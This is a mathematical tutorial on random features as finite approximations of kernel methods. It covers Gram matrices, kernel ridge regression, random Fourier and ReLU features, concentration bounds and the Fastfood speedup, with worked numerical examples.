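# Random features as finite approximations of kernel methods, and their use in proving that wide neural networks can fit their training data

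## Kernels, their spaces of functions, and random features

Kernel methods fit functions to data using a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs x and y are. The inputs enter the calculation only through k, and fitting means solving a system of linear equations. This makes kernel methods unusually easy to analyse, but the system has one equation for every data point, so large datasets require a lot of computation. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), proposed reducing the computation by drawing N functions at random and using weighted sums of them instead.

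A neural network with one hidden layer also computes a weighted sum of random functions if its hidden weights stay at their random starting values. Researchers have therefore used theorems about random features to prove theorems about neural networks, including that gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the error) can fit a wide network to its training data exactly.

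### Kernels and Gram matrices

Let the inputs be vectors of d numbers. A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, y) that passes a test on every finite set of points x₁, …, xₙ. Arrange the values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in an n-by-n table K, the Gram matrix of the points. For any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

must be zero or more. A matrix with this property is positive semidefinite.

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, states as a theorem that k passes this test, and so is a kernel, if and only if some map Ψ sends each input to a feature vector Ψ(x) such that k(x, y) = ⟨Ψ(x), Ψ(y)⟩. If such a map exists, the double sum above is the squared length of Σ cᵢΨ(xᵢ), so it cannot be negative. An arbitrary similarity score can fail the test. Suppose three points each have similarity 1 to themselves and −0.9 to each of the others. With all coefficients equal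 to 1, the sum is 3 − 5.4 = −2.4. No feature map can produce these similarities, because three unit vectors cannot all point nearly opposite to one another.

The standard example is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−τ²‖x − y‖²/2).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide, about 0.61 when they are 1/τ apart, and about 0.01 when they are 3/τ apart. Other texts write the scale differently. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandwidth γ, equal to √2/τ. Using τ is convenient for random features because it is the standard deviation of the random frequencies that generate the kernel. Kernels also exist for inputs that are not vectors, such as strings, graphs and molecules.

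### The kernel space and its norm

Each kernel determines a space of functions, called its reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, or kernel space for short. Fixing one argument of the kernel at a point xᵢ gives a function of the other argument, k(·, xᵢ), which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on xᵢ. The space consists of all finite weighted sums of these functions, f = Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is the double sum from the test for a kernel. A theorem that Aronszajn published in 1950 guarantees exactly one such space for every kernel, as Kanagawa and colleagues recount.

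*Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) describes a Hilbert space as "essentially a Euclidean space with potentially infinite dimension". The Gaussian kernel's space has infinite dimension because a bump at a new centre is never a weighted sum of any finite number of bumps at other centres.

The kernel norm is easier to grasp through feature vectors. The theorem in Daniely has a second half: the functions in the kernel space are exactly those of the form

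f(x) = ⟨v, Ψ(x)⟩,

and the norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest vector v that produces f. The word "shortest" matters because feature vectors can be redundant. Take one-dimensional inputs and the features Ψ(x) = (x, x)/√2, whose kernel is simply xy. The function f(x) = 3x arises from every v whose two entries add up to 3√2. The shortest of these splits the total evenly and has length 3, so ‖f‖ = 3.

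A small norm limits how fast a function can change. Since f(x) − f(y) = ⟨v, Ψ(x) − Ψ(y)⟩, the change is at most the length of v times the distance between the two feature vectors:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)).

For the Gaussian kernel with τ = 1, two points about 0.14 apart have k(x, y) = 0.99. The square root is then 0.14, and a function that rises from −1 to +1 between the two points must have a norm of at least 14.1. For the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖), which has a kink at x = y, the same rise needs a norm of only 3.9. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing which functions count as smooth. Many later results apply to functions whose norm is at most some bound M, and M can be very large for a function that looks simple on a plot.

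### Kernel ridge regression

Suppose that the n training points carry labels y₁, …, yₙ, collected in a vector Y. Kernel ridge regression picks the function f in the kernel space that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

The first term is the average squared error on the data. The second penalizes the norm, and λ > 0 sets the balance between them.

The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, but the answer always has the finite form f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), with one bump per training point. This is the representer theorem, which *Learning PSD-valued functions using kernel sums-of-squares* (2021) states in the same form. The reason is short. Split the vector v behind any candidate f into a part built from the training points' feature vectors and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on the values f(xᵢ), yet it adds length, so the minimiser has none.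 Substituting the finite form into the objective leaves n linear equations for the coefficients α:

(K + nλI) α = Y,

where I is the identity matrix. If K is invertible and λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches interpolation, meaning that f matches every training label exactly. Of all the functions in the space that do so, it is the one with the smallest norm.

### Smallest eigenvalue and condition number

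How hard these equations are to solve accurately depends on the eigenvalues of K, the factors by which K stretches certain directions, called its eigenvectors. For example, with two training points and the Gaussian kernel, K has rows (1, r) and (r, 1), where r = k(x₁, x₂). Its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r, respectively. The smallest eigenvalue is λmin = 1 − r, and the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is (1 + r)/(1 − r).

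With τ = 1 and the points 2 apart, r is about 0.14 and the condition number is 1.3. If the points are only about 0.14 apart, r rises to 0.99, λmin falls to 0.01 and the condition number is 199. Any pair of labels can still be fitted exactly. If both labels are 1, the coefficients are about 0.5 each. If the labels are 1 and −1, the coefficients are 100 and −100, and the fitted function has the norm of 14.1 found above. Noise in the labels is magnified in the same way. Changing them from (1, 1) to (1.01, 0.99) moves the coefficients from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 1.5 and −0.5.

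Gradient descent also slows down. When it adjusts the vector v to reduce half the sum of squared errors, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 minus the step size times the eigenvalue. With a step size of 1/1.99, the error along (1, 1) vanishes in one step. The error along (1, −1) falls by only half a percent per step, so it takes more than 900 steps to reach a hundredth of its initial value.

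The ridge penalty reduces the problem but makes the fit less accurate. It adds nλ to every eigenvalue, so with nλ = 0.1 the condition number drops from 199 to 19. The fitted values for the labels 1 and −1, which were hard to fit, are now only 0.09 and −0.09, while those for the labels 1 and 1, which were easy to fit, are still 0.95.

### The cost, and random features as a way round it

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) state in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* that kernel ridge regression needs order n² memory and order n³ time. The memory is for storing the table K, and the time is for solving n equations in n unknowns. For 100,000 data points, K has ten billion entries, which take 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and solving the equations takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Doubling the data multiplies the memory by four and the time by eight. After fitting, predicting at a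 new point generally requires evaluating the kernel between that point and each of the n training points.

A random feature avoids the table. It is a function ψ(ω, x) of the input x and a parameter ω, with a probability distribution for ω such that

k(x, y) = E[ψ(ω, x) ψ(ω, y)],

where E denotes the average over ω. In many results each feature must also be bounded, |ψ(ω, x)| ≤ C.

For example, let ω be a random direction, and let ψ(ω, x) be +1 or −1 depending on which side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to ω the point x lies. The product ψ(ω, x)ψ(ω, y) is −1 when the plane separates x from y and +1 otherwise. If the angle between x and y is θ, a random plane separates them with probability θ/π. The kernel is the expected value of this product, so k(x, y) = 1 − 2θ/π, which is 1/3 when θ is 60 degrees.

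Now draw N independent parameters ω₁, …, ω_N and replace the average by a sample average:

k_N(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ ψ(ωᵢ, x) ψ(ωᵢ, y).

Its Gram matrix on the data is K_N. In the example with planes, ten draws can give 0.2 or 0.4 for two points at 60 degrees, but never one third; more draws allow values closer to it. The random feature model is the set of functions

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ ψ(ωᵢ, x),

in which the draws stay fixed and fitting adjusts only the weights a₁, …, a_N.

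Ridge regression on these weights is ordinary linear regression with N columns. Let Z be the n-by-N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ψ(ωⱼ, xᵢ)/√N. The penalty is now λ times the squared length of a, and the best weights are

a = (ZᵀZ + nλI)⁻¹ Zᵀ Y.

Liu and colleagues report that fitting N random features to n points takes order nN memory and order nN² time. With 100,000 points and 1,000 features, this is 0.8 gigabytes and about 10¹¹ operations, ten thousand times fewer than before. A standard matrix identity lets us write the same solution as a = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + nλI)⁻¹Y, and ZZᵀ is exactly K_N. Fitting N random features is therefore kernel ridge regression with k_N in place of k.

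The entries of K_N are correct on average, but the fitted function need not be. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) notes that the fit depends nonlinearly on the random kernel, so its average error does not follow from the average kernel alone. For example, take a single data point fitted with no penalty, and suppose that k(x₁, x₁) = 1 and that its random version is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The coefficient y₁/k_N(x₁, x₁) is then 2y₁ or about 0.67y₁, which averages 1.33y₁, whereas the exact kernel gives y₁. Underestimating the kernel value changes the coefficient more than overestimating it by the same amount, which is why accurate kernel values and good conditioning are both needed.

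### A neural network with a frozen hidden layer

A two-layer network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ is the weight vector of hidden unit i, the numbers aᵢ are the output weights, and σ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, max(0, z). Draw the vectors wᵢ at random, freeze them, and train only the output weights. With ω = w, ψ(w, x) = σ(w · x) and N = m, this is the random feature model, term for term. The corresponding kernel is k(x, y) = E[σ(w · x) σ(w · y)]. Units with a bias, an added constant inside σ, fit the same scheme if every input gets an extra coordinate equal to 1.

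The identity is exact at every width. When training also changes the hidden weights, the relevant kernel is instead the neural tangent kernel, which in general describes the network only approximately.

As the width grows, the sum over hidden units becomes an average, f(x) = E[v(w) σ(w · x)], where the function v replaces the output weights. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) uses this form and notes that ‖f‖² ≤ E[v(w)²]. This follows from the "shortest vector" rule, since different choices of v can give the same f, and ‖f‖² is the smallest value of E[v(w)²] among them. For example, if σ is an odd function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and w and −w are equally likely, then adding any even function of w to v leaves f unchanged, because the added function's contributions at w and −w cancel.

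Frozen random layers are older than the link to kernels. Rahimi and Recht's 2008 paper *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* traces them to the randomly connected "associator units" of the earliest neural networks, which computed random yes-or-no functions of the input. On three classification problems, Rahimi and Recht compared frozen random threshold functions with AdaBoost, an algorithm that selects such functions one at a time to suit the data. The random version needed more functions to reach similar accuracy, but reached it between ten and a thousand times faster.

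Replacing K by K_N raises three questions. The first is how many features are needed to approximate the kernel and the functions in its space, since the savings disappear if N has to be as large as n. The second is when the resulting equations are well conditioned. With fewer features than data points, K_N always has a zero eigenvalue and some labels are impossible to fit, while two nearly identical inputs can make λmin tiny however many features there are. The third is what the answers prove about training. If the hidden layer is frozen, training is a least-squares problem, and a positive λmin of K_N is enough for an exact fit. If the hidden weights move too, a proof must also control how far they move. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a theorem for networks whose weights barely move may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn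 features.

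## Approximating the values of a kernel

A sample average can approximate a kernel only if there are random functions whose products average to the kernel. Rahimi and Recht found such functions, waves with random frequencies, for every continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, including the Gaussian kernel.

### Random Fourier features

Bochner's theorem, a classical result of harmonic analysis, describes this class exactly. A continuous real function of x − y that equals 1 at x = y is a kernel if and only if

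k(x, y) = E[cos(ω · (x − y))]

for some probability distribution of the frequency vector ω. This distribution is the kernel's spectral measure, and a Fourier transform recovers it from k. One direction of the theorem is easy to check. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the double sum from the test for a kernel becomes, for each fixed ω,

(Σᵢ cᵢ cos(ω · xᵢ))² + (Σᵢ cᵢ sin(ω · xᵢ))²,

which cannot be negative, and neither can its average. The harder direction guarantees that every kernel of this class has a spectral measure to sample from.

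For the Gaussian kernel exp(−τ²‖x − y‖²/2), the entries of ω are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Then ω · (x − y) is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ‖x − y‖. The cosine of a mean-0 Gaussian number with standard deviation ν averages exp(−ν²/2), so the average of cos(ω · (x − y)) equals the kernel. For the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖), *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* (Mahabadi, Silwal and Wagner, 2026) gives a way to sample ω that is equivalent to dividing a standard Gaussian vector by the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian number. Small divisors occasionally produce very high frequencies, which correspond to the kernel's kink at x = y.

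Given N independent frequencies, Rahimi and Recht map each input to 2N numbers:

z(x) = (1/√N) (cos(ω₁ · x), sin(ω₁ · x), …, cos(ω_N · x), sin(ω_N · x)).

By the same identity for cosines, the inner product of two such vectors is

k_N(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ · (x − y)).

Each term has expected value k(x, y), so the estimate is unbiased for every N. For example, with τ = 1, the Gaussian kernel equals 0.61 for two numbers that are 1 apart. If the sampled frequencies are 0.3, −0.8 and 1.5, the estimate is the average of their cosines, 0.96, 0.70 and 0.07, which is 0.57.

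A second version uses a single cosine with a random shift, ψ(x) = √2 cos(ω · x + b), where b is uniform between 0 and 2π. The product ψ(x)ψ(y) equals cos(ω · (x − y)) plus cos(ω · (x + y) + 2b), and the random shift makes the extra term average to zero. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, compared the two versions at equal length, 2N numbers per input. For the Gaussian kernel, writing k for k(x, y), their formulas give these variances:

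- sine and cosine: (1 − k²)²/(2N);
- shifted cosine: (1 + (1 − k²)²)/(4N).

The sine-cosine version is never less accurate than the shifted-cosine version. Its error goes to zero as the points approach each other, while the shifted-cosine version always has a variance of at least 1/(4N). Even so, Sutherland and Schneider found that all three machine-learning libraries they knew of used the shifted cosine.

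Making the frequencies orthogonal to one another reduces the error further. An approximation that Liu and colleagues give for large d implies that, when the points are 1/τ apart, an estimate from d orthogonal frequencies has about 92% less variance than one from d independent frequencies. The advantage shrinks at larger distances.

### Step and ReLU features

A frozen hidden layer of a neural network uses other functions of the same random projections. Let w be a standard Gaussian vector, and let θ be the angle between x and y. The step function equals 1 if w · x is positive and 0 otherwise. Since a random plane separates x from y with probability θ/π, both features equal 1 with probability (1 − θ/π)/2. Multiplying by 2 gives the arc-cosine kernel of order 0,

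k(x, y) = 1 − θ/π.

The ReLU, max(0, w · x), similarly leads to the arc-cosine kernel of order 1, again after multiplying by 2:

k(x, y) = (‖x‖‖y‖/π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Cho and Saul introduced this family in 2009, as *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) recounts. For two vectors of length 1, the order-1 kernel is 1 when they coincide, 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0 when they are opposite, since no ReLU unit without a bias is active on both x and −x. *Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018) points out that the order-0 kernel gives every input a feature vector of length 1, whereas the order-1 kernel preserves the input's length.

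ReLU features give noisier estimates than sine-cosine features. The sine-cosine map gives k_N(x, x) = 1 exactly, but with N ReLU units and ‖x‖ = 1 the estimate of k(x, x) has variance 5/N, so with 1,000 units it is typically off by about 0.07. ReLU features with Gaussian weights are also unbounded, so the bound derived next, which requires features of size at most C, does not apply directly. Related inequalities for unbounded variables still give errors that shrink as 1/√N.

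### From one pair to a finite set of points

For a fixed pair x, y, the estimate k_N(x, y) is an average of N independent numbers between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average strays from its expected value, and its proof is short. For any u > 0, the average exceeds its expected value by t or more exactly when exp(u · (deviation)) is at least exp(ut). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−ut) times the expected value of exp(u · (deviation)). Because the N terms are independent, that expected value is a product of N factors, one per term. Each factor is at most exp(u²/(2N²)), since the terms lie between −1 and 1. The product is therefore at most exp(u²/(2N)), and setting u = Nt gives exp(−Nt²/2). Downward deviations obey the same bound, so

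P(|k_N(x, y) − k(x, y)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−Nt²/2).

If a scalar feature is instead bounded by C, its products lie between −C² and C², and the exponent becomes −Nt²/(2C⁴).

To hold the error for one pair below 0.1 with probability 99%, about 1,060 frequencies are enough. The input dimension d plays no part.

A Gram matrix needs many pairs at once. Among n points there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is less than n² exp(−Nε²/2). All pairs are therefore accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

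N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(n²/δ).

For 1,000 points, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(10⁸) = 18.4 and N is about 3,700. This is more than the number of points, so at this size the guarantee shows no advantage over using the exact kernel. It does show one for larger datasets, since a million points need only about 6,450 frequencies. N grows much faster with precision than with the number of points, because halving ε multiplies N by four.

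Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, which is at most 1/2 for the Gaussian kernel, and reduces the requirement for 1,000 points from 3,700 to about 2,100.

These bounds control absolute error, which can be uninformative for close points. If k(x, y) = 0.99, the squared distance between the two feature vectors is 2 − 2k = 0.02, and an error of 0.1 in k would change it by 0.2. *Relative Error Embeddings for the Gaussian Kernel Distance* (2016) raises this problem. At such points, the sine-cosine features are much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. With 3,700 frequencies, the variance formula gives a typical error of only 0.0002 when k = 0.99, about 2% of 1 − k. Even if every entry of the approximate Gram matrix is accurate, the matrix as a whole may not be close to K, because errors of ε in every entry can add up to an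 error of nε in an eigenvalue.

### Every pair in a bounded region

New inputs arrive after the frequencies are fixed, so a bound on the error for every pair of inputs in a region is useful too. A region contains infinitely many pairs, so adding up their failure probabilities no longer works. Rahimi and Recht solved this with a covering argument, which Sutherland and Schneider later tightened.

Let ℓ be the diameter of the region, and let ρ be the root-mean-square length of ω, which is τ√d for the Gaussian kernel. The error depends only on the difference x − y, and at most (4ℓ/r)^d balls of radius r cover all possible differences. Two conditions together keep the error below ε everywhere:

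- At the centre of every ball, the error is below ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this fails with probability at most 2(4ℓ/r)^d exp(−Nε²/8).
- The error changes too slowly to grow by another ε/2 within a ball, which holds if its slope is below ε/(2r). The slope's mean square is at most ρ², so by Markov's inequality this fails with probability at most (2rρ/ε)².

Small balls make the second condition likely but multiply the number of centres. Choosing r to balance the two gives, for ε ≤ ρℓ,

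P(error ≥ ε for some pair) ≤ 66 (ρℓ/ε)² exp(−Nε²/(4(d + 2))).

The constant was 256 in the 2007 version. Lowering it to 66 makes little difference, because N depends on the constant only through its logarithm. For the ten-dimensional unit cube with τ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the constant 256 gives about 93,000 frequencies and 66 gives about 86,000. Sutherland and Schneider's sharper version, which uses Bernstein's inequality, reduces the number to about 42,000. The bound gives no information for the Laplace kernel, because ρ is infinite.

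According to *Relative Error Embeddings for the Gaussian Kernel Distance*, Sriperumbudur and Szabó also improved the constants and showed that the rate is optimal. *The Error Probability of Random Fourier Features is Dimensionality Independent* (2017) argues that the error probability does not depend on d.

Sutherland and Schneider approximated the Gaussian kernel on an interval, using 1,000 evenly spaced points and repeating each trial 1,000 times. The measured errors were smaller than the bounds, which were all fairly loose. The average largest error did fall at the predicted rate, in proportion to the number of features raised to a power between −0.502 and −0.496.

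Kernel values matter mainly for the predictions they produce, and worst-case bounds on the error in those predictions are very weak. Sutherland and Schneider show that if every approximate kernel value is within ε of the true value, a ridge regression prediction changes by at most ε(1 + λ)/λ², for labels with a root mean square of 1. With λ = 0.1, this is 110ε. Using the bound for 1,000 points, guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would take about 45 million frequencies. Approximating functions directly, rather than through kernel values, gives far more useful guarantees.

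### The 2007 experiments

Rahimi and Recht compared ridge regression on random features with support vector machines (SVMs), the standard kernel classifiers of the time, and with the Core Vector Machine, a fast approximate SVM. Their tests used at most 5,000 frequencies. Besides waves, they tested binning features, which divide the input space into a grid with random spacing and a random shift, and record which cell contains the input. With a suitable distribution of spacings, two points share a cell with probability k(x, y). This works for the Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences, but not for the Gaussian kernel, which would require negative probabilities for some spacings.

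| Dataset | Fourier features | Binning features | Core Vector Machine | Exact SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: 6,500 examples, 21 inputs | 3.6%, 20 s (N = 300) | 5.3%, 3 min (350 grids) | 5.5%, 51 s | 11%, 31 s |
| Census: 18,000 examples, 119 inputs | 5%, 36 s (N = 500) | 7.5%, 19 min (30 grids) | 8.8%, 7.5 min | 9%, 13 min |
| Adult: 32,000 examples, 123 inputs | 14.9%, 9 s (N = 500) | 15.3%, 1.5 min (30 grids) | 14.8%, 73 min | 15.1%, 7 min |
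| Forest Cover: 522,000 examples, 54 inputs | 11.6%, 71 min (N = 5,000) | 2.2%, 25 min (50 grids) | 2.3%, 7.5 h | 2.2%, 44 h |

The percentages are test errors. For CPU and Census, which are regression problems, they are relative root-mean-square errors, and for the other two datasets they are the share of wrong answers. The times are training times on 2007 hardware. On a fifth dataset, KDDCUP99, 50 frequencies gave an error of 7.3%, but Rahimi and Recht note that training on just 50 of its 4.9 million examples gives about 8%, so this dataset is a poor test.

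The accuracy of the kernel values does not explain these results. For the CPU data, 300 frequencies guarantee an error of at most 0.38 across all pairs of examples, a very weak bound, yet Fourier features had the lowest test error. For Forest Cover, 5,000 frequencies guarantee an error of at most 0.11, yet Fourier features made five times as many mistakes as the exact SVM. Rahimi and Recht say this is because Forest Cover depends on remembering local detail, which grid cells preserve and smooth waves blur.

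The method is still used where kernels are especially slow to compute. *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (Wang, Liu and Ding, 2026) studies problems in which each input is a bag of points. Computing one exact kernel value between two bags of 1,000 points takes a million evaluations, whereas random features reduce each bag to one averaged vector. On 41 real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that random features substantially reduced computation with competitive accuracy.

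### Computing the features faster

Random features remove the n-by-n table but require multiplying each input x by an N-by-d matrix of random numbers to compute ω₁ · x, …, ω_N · x. The multiplication takes order Nd time per input, and storing the matrix takes order Nd memory. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so 3,700 frequencies require about 11 million multiplications per image.

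Le, Sarlos and Smola (2014), in *Fastfood*, replaced the random matrix by a product of simple ones. In the simplified form that Mahabadi and colleagues analyse, for N = d and τ = 1, the product is

V = √d · H G H B.

Here B is a diagonal matrix of random signs, G is a diagonal matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and H is the Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1/√d in a fixed pattern. Because of this pattern, one can multiply by H in order d log d time without storing it. If d is not a power of 2, one pads the input with zeros. For larger N, one uses several blocks, each with a new independent draw of G, and for other values of τ, one multiplies V by τ.

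When V acts on a difference z = x − y, the signs and the first Hadamard transform produce u = HBz, which has the same length as z but spreads it almost evenly over the d coordinates. G then multiplies each coordinate by a Gaussian number, and the second transform adds the results with different signs. Every entry of Vz is therefore a sum of terms ±gⱼuⱼ. This sum is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖z‖, the same distribution as ω · z for an independent frequency ω, so the kernel estimate remains unbiased.

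However, the entries are not independent, because they all depend on the same d Gaussian numbers. The first transform keeps this dependence from ruining the estimate. Without it, if x and y differed in only one coordinate, every entry of Vz would have the same absolute value, so all the cosines would be equal and d features would contain no more information than one.

Le and colleagues measured their method as 24 times as fast as ordinary random features for d = 1,024 and N = 16,384. For d = 8,192 and N = 65,536, it was 199 times as fast and reduced memory use by a factor of 2,048. At equal N, its kernel errors were indistinguishable from those of independent frequencies, and regression accuracy was virtually the same.

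Their theoretical guarantee was much weaker. For one block of d features, it bounds the error, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, by

2τ‖x − y‖ √(ln(2/δ) ln(2d/δ)/d).

The error can never exceed 2, but this bound grows with the distance between the points. With d = 1,024, δ = 0.01 and two points 10/τ apart, the bound is 5. Le and colleagues called it pessimistic. *Recycling Randomness with Structure for Sublinear time Kernel Expansions* (2016) adds that the analysis covers only the Gaussian kernel.

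In October 2026 Mahabadi and colleagues proved that the dependence on distance is unnecessary. Their map takes order (d + N) log d time, and for every fixed pair and every η between 0 and 1 it satisfies

P(|k_N(x, y) − k(x, y)| ≥ t) ≤ η + 2 exp(−Nt²/(4 ln(2d/η))).

With η = δ and N = d, this is the old bound without the factor τ‖x − y‖. In the example above, it gives 0.5 instead of 5. Independent frequencies would give 0.09.

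The proof follows that of Hoeffding's inequality except at the step where independence turns the expected value of a product into a product of expected values. Because the terms here are dependent, it uses an inequality of Brascamp and Lieb at that step instead. This inequality applies to functions of the projections of a single Gaussian vector onto many directions. If the directions are well spread, N dependent terms concentrate like cN independent ones for some c below 1. In Fastfood, u is spread evenly enough that c is at least 1/(2 ln(2d/η)) with probability at least 1 − η. Le and colleagues used the slope of the cosine, which made their bound depend on the distance, whereas the new proof uses only the fact that cosines lie between −1 and 1. Mahabadi and colleagues found the proofs in exchanges with AI models, mainly GPT 5.6 Sol. They also extend the result to other kernels that depend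 only on distance, such as the Laplace kernel, with somewhat larger constants.

Mahabadi and colleagues compare five methods by the features and time needed for an error of ε at a fixed pair. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and writing Δ for the largest distance between points:

- Independent frequencies need 1/ε² features and d/ε² time.
- Fastfood under its original analysis needs Δ²/ε² features and d + Δ²/ε² time.
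- A 2024 method that first reduces the dimension of the input needs 1/ε² features and d + 1/ε⁴ time.
- An earlier 2026 method, which first maps the input onto a sphere and then applies Fastfood, needs 1/ε³ features and d + εΔ² + 1/ε³ time.
- Fastfood under the new analysis needs 1/ε² features and d + 1/ε² time.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the time is about 100 million for independent frequencies and 20,000 for the new analysis.

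The omitted logarithms are substantial. To guarantee an error of 0.1 for one pair with probability 99% when d = 8,192, the new bound requires about 36,000 features, compared with 1,060 independent frequencies. Computing these features still takes roughly one-fifteenth as many operations, but the regression that follows takes order nN² time and would be over a thousand times slower. Since Le and colleagues saw no difference in error at equal N, much of this gap probably comes from the proof rather than the method.

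No other map can be much faster. Mahabadi and colleagues prove that any random map with error at most ε and failure probability δ for each pair, where ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ ε⁴, takes time of at least order

d + ln(1/δ)/(ε² ln(1/ε)).

The first term is the time to read the input. The proof of the second uses about 1/(2√δ) points on a line, spaced far enough apart that the kernel between any two is at most ε/2. The exact Gram matrix is then almost the identity, and for some draw of the map the approximate Gram matrix must also be close to the identity. A theorem of Alon shows that a matrix this close to the identity has rank of at least the order of the second term. Since a Gram matrix of N-dimensional feature vectors has rank at most N, N must be at least that large, whether or not the map uses waves.

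## Approximating a function from the kernel's space

Accurate kernel values do not guarantee that a random feature model can reproduce a particular function. Suppose f = Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ). Replacing k by k_N gives a function that the random feature model can represent, but if each kernel value is off by up to ε, the sum can be off by up to ε Σ|cᵢ|. In the earlier example, where two points about 0.14 apart have labels 1 and −1, the coefficients are 100 and −100, so keeping the error in f to at most 0.1 requires kernel values accurate to 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality then requires a number of features proportional to (Σ|cᵢ|)², which is 40,000 here, although ‖f‖² is only 200. Some functions in the kernel space are only limits of such sums and have no finite list of coefficients.

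Daniely's 2026 paper avoids both problems by sampling the function itself instead of the kernel. The number of features then depends on the function only through its norm.

### Writing the function as an average

As with the very wide networks described earlier, every function in the kernel space has the form

f(x) = E[v(ω) ψ(ω, x)]

for some coefficient function v. The shortest choice of v satisfies E[v(ω)²] = ‖f‖². Suppose that ‖f‖ ≤ M. The argument below works for any v that produces f and has E[v(ω)²] ≤ M².

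The coefficient function v has a simple formula for some functions f. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) derives this formula for powers of x₀ · x, where x₀ and x have length 1, ω is a standard Gaussian vector and the features are σ(ω · x). If σ is the sign function, the features are the +1 or −1 labels from the example with random planes, and the linear function f(x) = x₀ · x has the coefficient function v(ω) = √(π/2) (x₀ · ω). The average square of v is π/2, so the norm of f is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25.

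Now draw ω₁, …, ω_N and replace the average by a sample average:

f_N(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ v(ωᵢ) ψ(ωᵢ, x).

This is a random feature model with weights aᵢ = v(ωᵢ)/√N. Its expected value at every x is f(x). The variance of an average of N independent terms is the variance of one term divided by N, and a term's variance is at most its average square. Since |ψ| ≤ C,

E[(f_N(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[v(ω)² ψ(ω, x)²]/N ≤ C²M²/N.

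The root-mean-square error is therefore at most CM/√N. For C = M = 1, it is at most 0.1 with 100 features. The bound holds at every input, so it also holds on average over any distribution of inputs.

The function k(·, y) is a special case with the coefficient function v(ω) = ψ(ω, y), and sampling it gives exactly k_N(·, y). Its coefficients never exceed C, so the previous section could apply Hoeffding's inequality directly. Other functions in the space can have unbounded coefficients.

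*Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) proves the same rate, a mean squared error of order 1/N, for networks built from random functions of two inputs. Only the average of these functions has to be a kernel.

### Where the dimension enters

The input dimension d does not appear in CM/√N. By contrast, approximation on a regular grid with ten points per axis requires 10^d points. Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2022) note in *Nonparametric adaptive control and prediction* that grids are often practical only up to about four dimensions.

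Recht (2008), in *Approximation Theory*, a set of lecture slides, puts the phrase "dimension independent" in quotation marks when listing rates of this kind. The caution is justified, because M can depend on d. Take the Gaussian kernel and the function f(x) = exp(−β²‖x‖²/2), a bump with a different width from the kernel's own. Each draw ω now supplies a cosine and a sine, so v(ω) has two entries and C = 1 bounds the length of the pair. The bump is the average of cos(ω · x) over frequencies with standard deviation β, but the features come from frequencies with standard deviation τ. The coefficient of the cosine is therefore the ratio of the two probability densities, and the coefficient of the sine is zero. A Gaussian integral gives

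‖f‖² = (τ²/(β√(2τ² − β²)))^d for β < √2·τ.

With β = 1.2τ, the bump is about 17% narrower than the kernel, and ‖f‖² is about 1.11^d. For d = 10, ‖f‖² is about 2.9, and about 290 frequencies give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. For d = 100, ‖f‖² is about 47,000, and the bound requires about 4.7 million frequencies for the same error. If β is √2·τ or more, the bump is not in the kernel space.

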